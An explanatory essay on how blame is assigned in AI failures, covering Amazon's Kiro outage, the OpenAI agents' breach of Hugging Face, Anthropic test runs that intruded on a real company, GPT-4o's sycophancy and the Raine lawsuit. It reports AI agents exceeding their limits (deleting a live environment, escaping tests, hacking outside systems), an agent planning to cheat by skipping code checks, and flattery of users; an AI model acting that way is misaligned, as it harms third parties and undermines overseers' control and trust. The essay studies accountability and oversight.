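AWS's own history would be more useful, since it presumably covers many thousands of changes that engineers made by hand. Suppose it showed that engineers with broad permissions wrongly deleted a live environment once in 10,000 tasks, and Kiro once in 100. Amazon would be right that a manual action could cause the same outage, but Kiro would have made it a hundred times as likely. Narrower permissions would prevent the outage whether an engineer or Kiro made the mistake. Kiro and the permissions would both be causes, just as dirt and ball powder both jammed the M16.

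Knowing how other engineers supervise such tools would also help. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which 96 percent did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48 percent always checked it before committing it to a project. The company behind the survey sells a code-checking tool, and approving code is different from letting an agent change a live system. Still, the survey suggests that designers should expect even trained users to skip checks sometimes.

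The last method is to list what changed before the outage. Amazon launched Kiro in July 2025, then pressed its staff to use it, and may have updated it after the launch. At some point, someone also set the account's permissions too broadly. When that happened could be the most useful fact in the case. If engineers had worked safely with the same broad permissions for two years, the arrival of Kiro would be the likelier trigger, but if someone had widened them the week before the outage, Amazon's explanation would be much more plausible.

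On the public evidence, the permissions were a cause of the outage, and Kiro's choice was another if the newspaper's sources are right. Amazon's phrase "user error, not AI error" wrongly treats the two as alternatives. The new peer review doesn't show which mattered more, because a second engineer could stop a bad deletion whether a person or an agent proposed it. Amazon reviews such incidents through an internal process called Correction of Error, and publishing that review would probably answer most of these questions. But Amazon makes and sells Kiro and employs the engineer, so it has much the same conflict of interest as the Bureau of Ordnance.

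Amazon used similar language in a later rebuttal of reports that AI-written code had caused outages at its online store. It said that none of the outages involved AI-written code, and that only one recent incident had involved AI tools, with a cause unrelated to AI. In that incident, it said, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed user error and its own systems, which had let the error spread too far. But the outdated page, the tool's bad advice and the engineer's trust in it all seem to have contributed. An investigator could correct the page and ask the tool the same question, and could also show the old page to engineers to see how many drew the same wrong conclusion.

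### What makes AI failures easier to diagnose

The Navy had to infer what most of its torpedoes had done from a distant explosion or silence, but an AI agent can leave a record of every command it gave and every reply it received. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) identifies three kinds of evidence that an investigator needs: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used.

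Ezell and colleagues also sort the causes of an incident into three groups. *System factors* come from how developers trained and built the agent. *Contextual factors* come from the task, the tools and the information it received. *Cognitive errors* are the agent's failures to understand, decide or act correctly. By this scheme, Kiro's reported decision to delete the environment was a cognitive error. Its broad permissions were a contextual factor that Ezell and colleagues call excessive tool access, and a fault in the code that requests authorization would be a system factor. They regard cognitive errors as the most immediate causes of an incident but trace them back to system and contextual factors. An investigator who finds only that the AI made a bad decision has therefore stopped too early, as many investigators did after finding a pilot's mistake.

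Some agents also write out their reasoning as they work, in a record called a *chain of thought*. Ezell and colleagues describe a test in which this record revealed an OpenAI agent's plan to cheat by skipping checks on its code. Investigators could not have had such a record from the drowned P-47 pilot. But the record is not always reliable, because a model penalized for reasoning about cheating could learn to hide the behavior instead.

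The greatest advantage in investigating an AI failure is that the investigator can repeat the run many times. The Bureau of Ordnance would have had to spend $290,000 to fire 29 torpedoes. If one run of an agent cost $5, an investigator could do 299 for about $1,500. Every copy of a given version is also identical, so the investigator does not have to consider, as with pilots, whether one clumsy individual made most of the mistakes. But a flaw in one copy is in all of them, which is worse for users and makes it a design defect.

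Some actions are too rare to catch reliably even with many tests. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that in July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs of its models and found three cases in which a model had left its test environment and intruded on a real company. That is about one in 47,000 if each case involved a single run. At that rate, a tester would need roughly 141,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. Anthropic attributed the three cases to a misconfiguration at an outside evaluator. If the misconfiguration affected only a few hundred of the runs, the rate among those could be close to 1 percent, and 299 runs under the same faulty settings would probably have produced at least one intrusion.

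### What makes them harder

Random variation in an agent's behavior makes it easier for a maker to dismiss a complaint. A user might report that an agent deleted a file, and the maker might try the same instruction ten times without reproducing the deletion. If the agent deletes the file in 1 percent of runs, ten tries will miss the fault about 90 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904). The maker may then honestly conclude that the user did something wrong, as the Bureau did after Newport's torpedo tests.

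A maker can also change a system without telling its users. When the rifles began to jam in Vietnam, investigators could still get the old powder and buffer, but a user who complains about an online AI service in March may be unable to test the version that failed in January, unless the maker has kept it. In May 2025 someone modified the hidden instructions given to Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and it began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A user who saw one of these replies couldn't have traced it to the change.

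Even the maker may not know which change caused a failure. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Ezell and colleagues recount that OpenAI had made several changes that each looked beneficial individually, and that it thought the combination might have caused the problem. Testing each change separately would not have revealed such a fault. An investigator has to test the combinations as well, and ten changes can be combined in 1,024 ways. At 299 runs each, that would take about 306,000 runs.

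The records also belong to the maker or to the company using the agent. Ezell and colleagues note that existing databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports, which usually omit an agent's chain of thought and other sensitive information. Makers have some legitimate reasons to withhold this information, since logs can contain a customer's passwords or private messages, and a detailed account of a security failure could help someone repeat it. But an engineer accused of misusing an agent may need those logs to respond, and the company that holds them may be the one making the accusation.

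### Blaming the model for staff decisions

People can also make the opposite mistake and blame an AI model for decisions that its maker's staff made. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. On 21 July OpenAI said that two of its most capable models were responsible, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. OpenAI gave a broader explanation in its technical report in August. CyberScoop reports that the company called the breach a failure of alignment (getting a model to do what its makers intend) as much as a failure of security.

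Critics objected that even this blamed the models too much. On 3 September, in Amanpour and Company's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf said that OpenAI had neglected basic engineering practices that would have prevented the breach. Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute. She argued that talk of models having their own intentions was convenient for the company because it excused the staff while making the product seem extremely powerful. Two weeks later Townhall, a conservative news site, published Bolt's *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026), which had much the same message, as its title indicates.

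On 29 September the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go as fast as possible so the models could be released on time, and they added no safeguards. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the newspaper's summary and calls for OpenAI to replace its management. The account comes from the employees, but the newspaper had also seen messages between them and the executives.

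Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case against the staff in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. Their chronology comes mostly from OpenAI's disclosures.

| Date in 2026 | What staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents had gained internet access that the rules forbade | Let the test continue |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool had raised an alert | Advised that there was no need to stop |
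| 5–7 July | A second alert revealed a serious breach of an internal system | Made partial repairs, then resumed the tests |
| 10–13 July | Nothing yet about the breach of Hugging Face, which took place on these dates | Left the tests running |
| 20–29 July | OpenAI's own models were responsible | Shut the models down in stages |

Staff therefore had 45 days between the first warning and the breach. The warning in May probably looked less clear at the time than it does in hindsight, and researchers who test hacking skills must expect some strange behavior. That excuse is much weaker for the decision to resume on 7 July, three days before the breach began, because by then staff had seen the agents break into one of OpenAI's own systems. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the company acknowledged in its report that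 it had seen the problem in late May and let the test continue.

Nguyen and colleagues go too far, however, when they say that a model's outputs are only the result of human decisions. People chose the steel for the Liberty ships, but metallurgists still had to find out why it broke. If investigators studied only the managers at OpenAI, they might never learn which part of the training produced the behavior, and another company could repeat the failure even with better managers. An investigator could run the same test with an older model in the same insecure environment, and then with the newer model in a secure one. If the older model stayed within its limits, both the newer model's training and the staff's decisions contributed to the breach.

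For the breach in July, the staff's decisions matter more. The staff could have stopped the test without knowing why the agents were misbehaving, and they had at least three chances to do so. OpenAI both made and operated the models, so blaming the equipment does not clear the company, but it does shift attention from the executives who set the schedule to a technical problem that the company can present as new and difficult.

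Nguyen and colleagues fear that calling agents "rogue" will help companies escape liability, but a recent lawsuit suggests that it need not. In November 2026 the advocacy group Public Citizen and three other organizations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in California. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes agents acting without human control and still asks the court to hold the companies accountable. A dog's owner can be liable for a bite he did not order, but as of August courts had not yet settled whether to treat AI agents similarly, because the question was untested, according to AFP's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026).

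### Pleading misuse

When the user is a member of the public, the maker can argue that the user misused the product. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August for wrongful death, design defects and failure to warn. They argued that the chatbot had coaxed their son into killing himself. They begin their *First Amended Complaint* by describing him as an ordinary user who started using ChatGPT in September 2024 mainly for help with schoolwork, as millions of other teenagers do.

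In its response later that year, OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" had caused or contributed to the harm. Futurism reports that the company accused him of breaking its terms of service. According to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, OpenAI also said that he had a history of mental illness and had ignored the chatbot's suggestions to seek help.

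These are separate arguments, and the one about misuse seems weaker. A user can break a rule and still use a product in a way its maker should expect. If many teenagers confide in a chatbot, a rule against it is like an instruction not to confuse two identical levers. OpenAI's software also processes every message and could end a dangerous conversation, whereas a stove maker can't see a cook turn the valve the wrong way. OpenAI can fairly reply that cutting people off might harm some who have nobody else to talk to. That is a reason to design the safeguard carefully, but it doesn't make the use unforeseeable.

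OpenAI's argument about Adam's history is harder to answer because it concerns what would have happened without the chatbot. An investigator could replay the saved conversations to the same version of ChatGPT hundreds of times and ask psychiatrists to judge the replies. This would show whether dangerous replies were a regular feature of the product or a rare accident, but not how Adam would have acted if he had received better ones. The cause of his death would therefore remain in dispute even if a design defect were proven.

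His parents' case is one of many. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI by 1 December 2026. So many similar complaints are a good reason to examine the product, as repeated reports of duds should have been. But the lawsuits can't show how often the chatbot harms troubled users, because nobody has counted those who came to no harm or whom it helped. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* describes families in a San Francisco courtroom who are waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible.

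### Who can check a maker's account

Until recently, outsiders could learn little about an AI failure beyond what the maker chose to publish. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as employees. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes its work with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

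The Hugging Face incident shows why the scope of an investigation matters as much as the right to publish. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, had already written a report on it at OpenAI's invitation. Nguyen and colleagues note that the report did not assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or of its internal investigation, both central to whether staff or models were to blame. Khlaaf complained that METR had worked from the agents' messages and chains of thought without the system logs, and had drawn conclusions that favored the company. She wants mandatory audits by inspectors the company does not choose, as in aviation and nuclear power. METR did at least state what it had left out, so readers could see that it had not cleared the staff.

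A redaction can also remove the evidence that a blamed operator needs. If a report concluded that an agent ignored a clear instruction, the supporting log might contain confidential details of the maker's system. The company could black out the log, and readers would have to trust the evaluator's conclusion without seeing the evidence. Unlike the NTSB in the *McCain* case, the embedded evaluators depend on agreements with the companies they evaluate.

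European law goes further in principle. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible remedies to the European Commission. But Constantin notes that the rules may not cover the model that OpenAI blames, and some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, a draft EU code of practice called for companies to describe the "chain of events" and analyze the root cause, but the EU had not explained how to do this or what evidence to use. A company could satisfy such a rule by reporting user error and investigating no further.

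The Commission may soon test its powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that their agents had hacked outside systems.

The United States has more inquiries but no single investigator. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries into the Hugging Face incident by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and, separately, California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight states also sued OpenAI on 14 October over various other alleged violations. Subpoenas and lawsuits can force a company to hand over records that it would never give a voluntary evaluator. But prosecutors and regulators look for violations of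 the law, and a company that expects to be sued has a strong reason to admit as little as possible. The Royal Air Force had the same problem with boards that investigated both cause and blame.

None of these bodies is likely to examine an incident as small as the Kiro outage, which lasted 13 hours, affected a tool for tracking spending, and prompted no questions from customers. Employers and makers will probably blame users most often in disputes of this size, and at present the company's own review is usually the only one. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and the companies using their agents keep the relevant logs and give them to investigators on request. An engineer who thought Amazon's verdict unfair would also need the right to request the logs, and somebody independent to read them.
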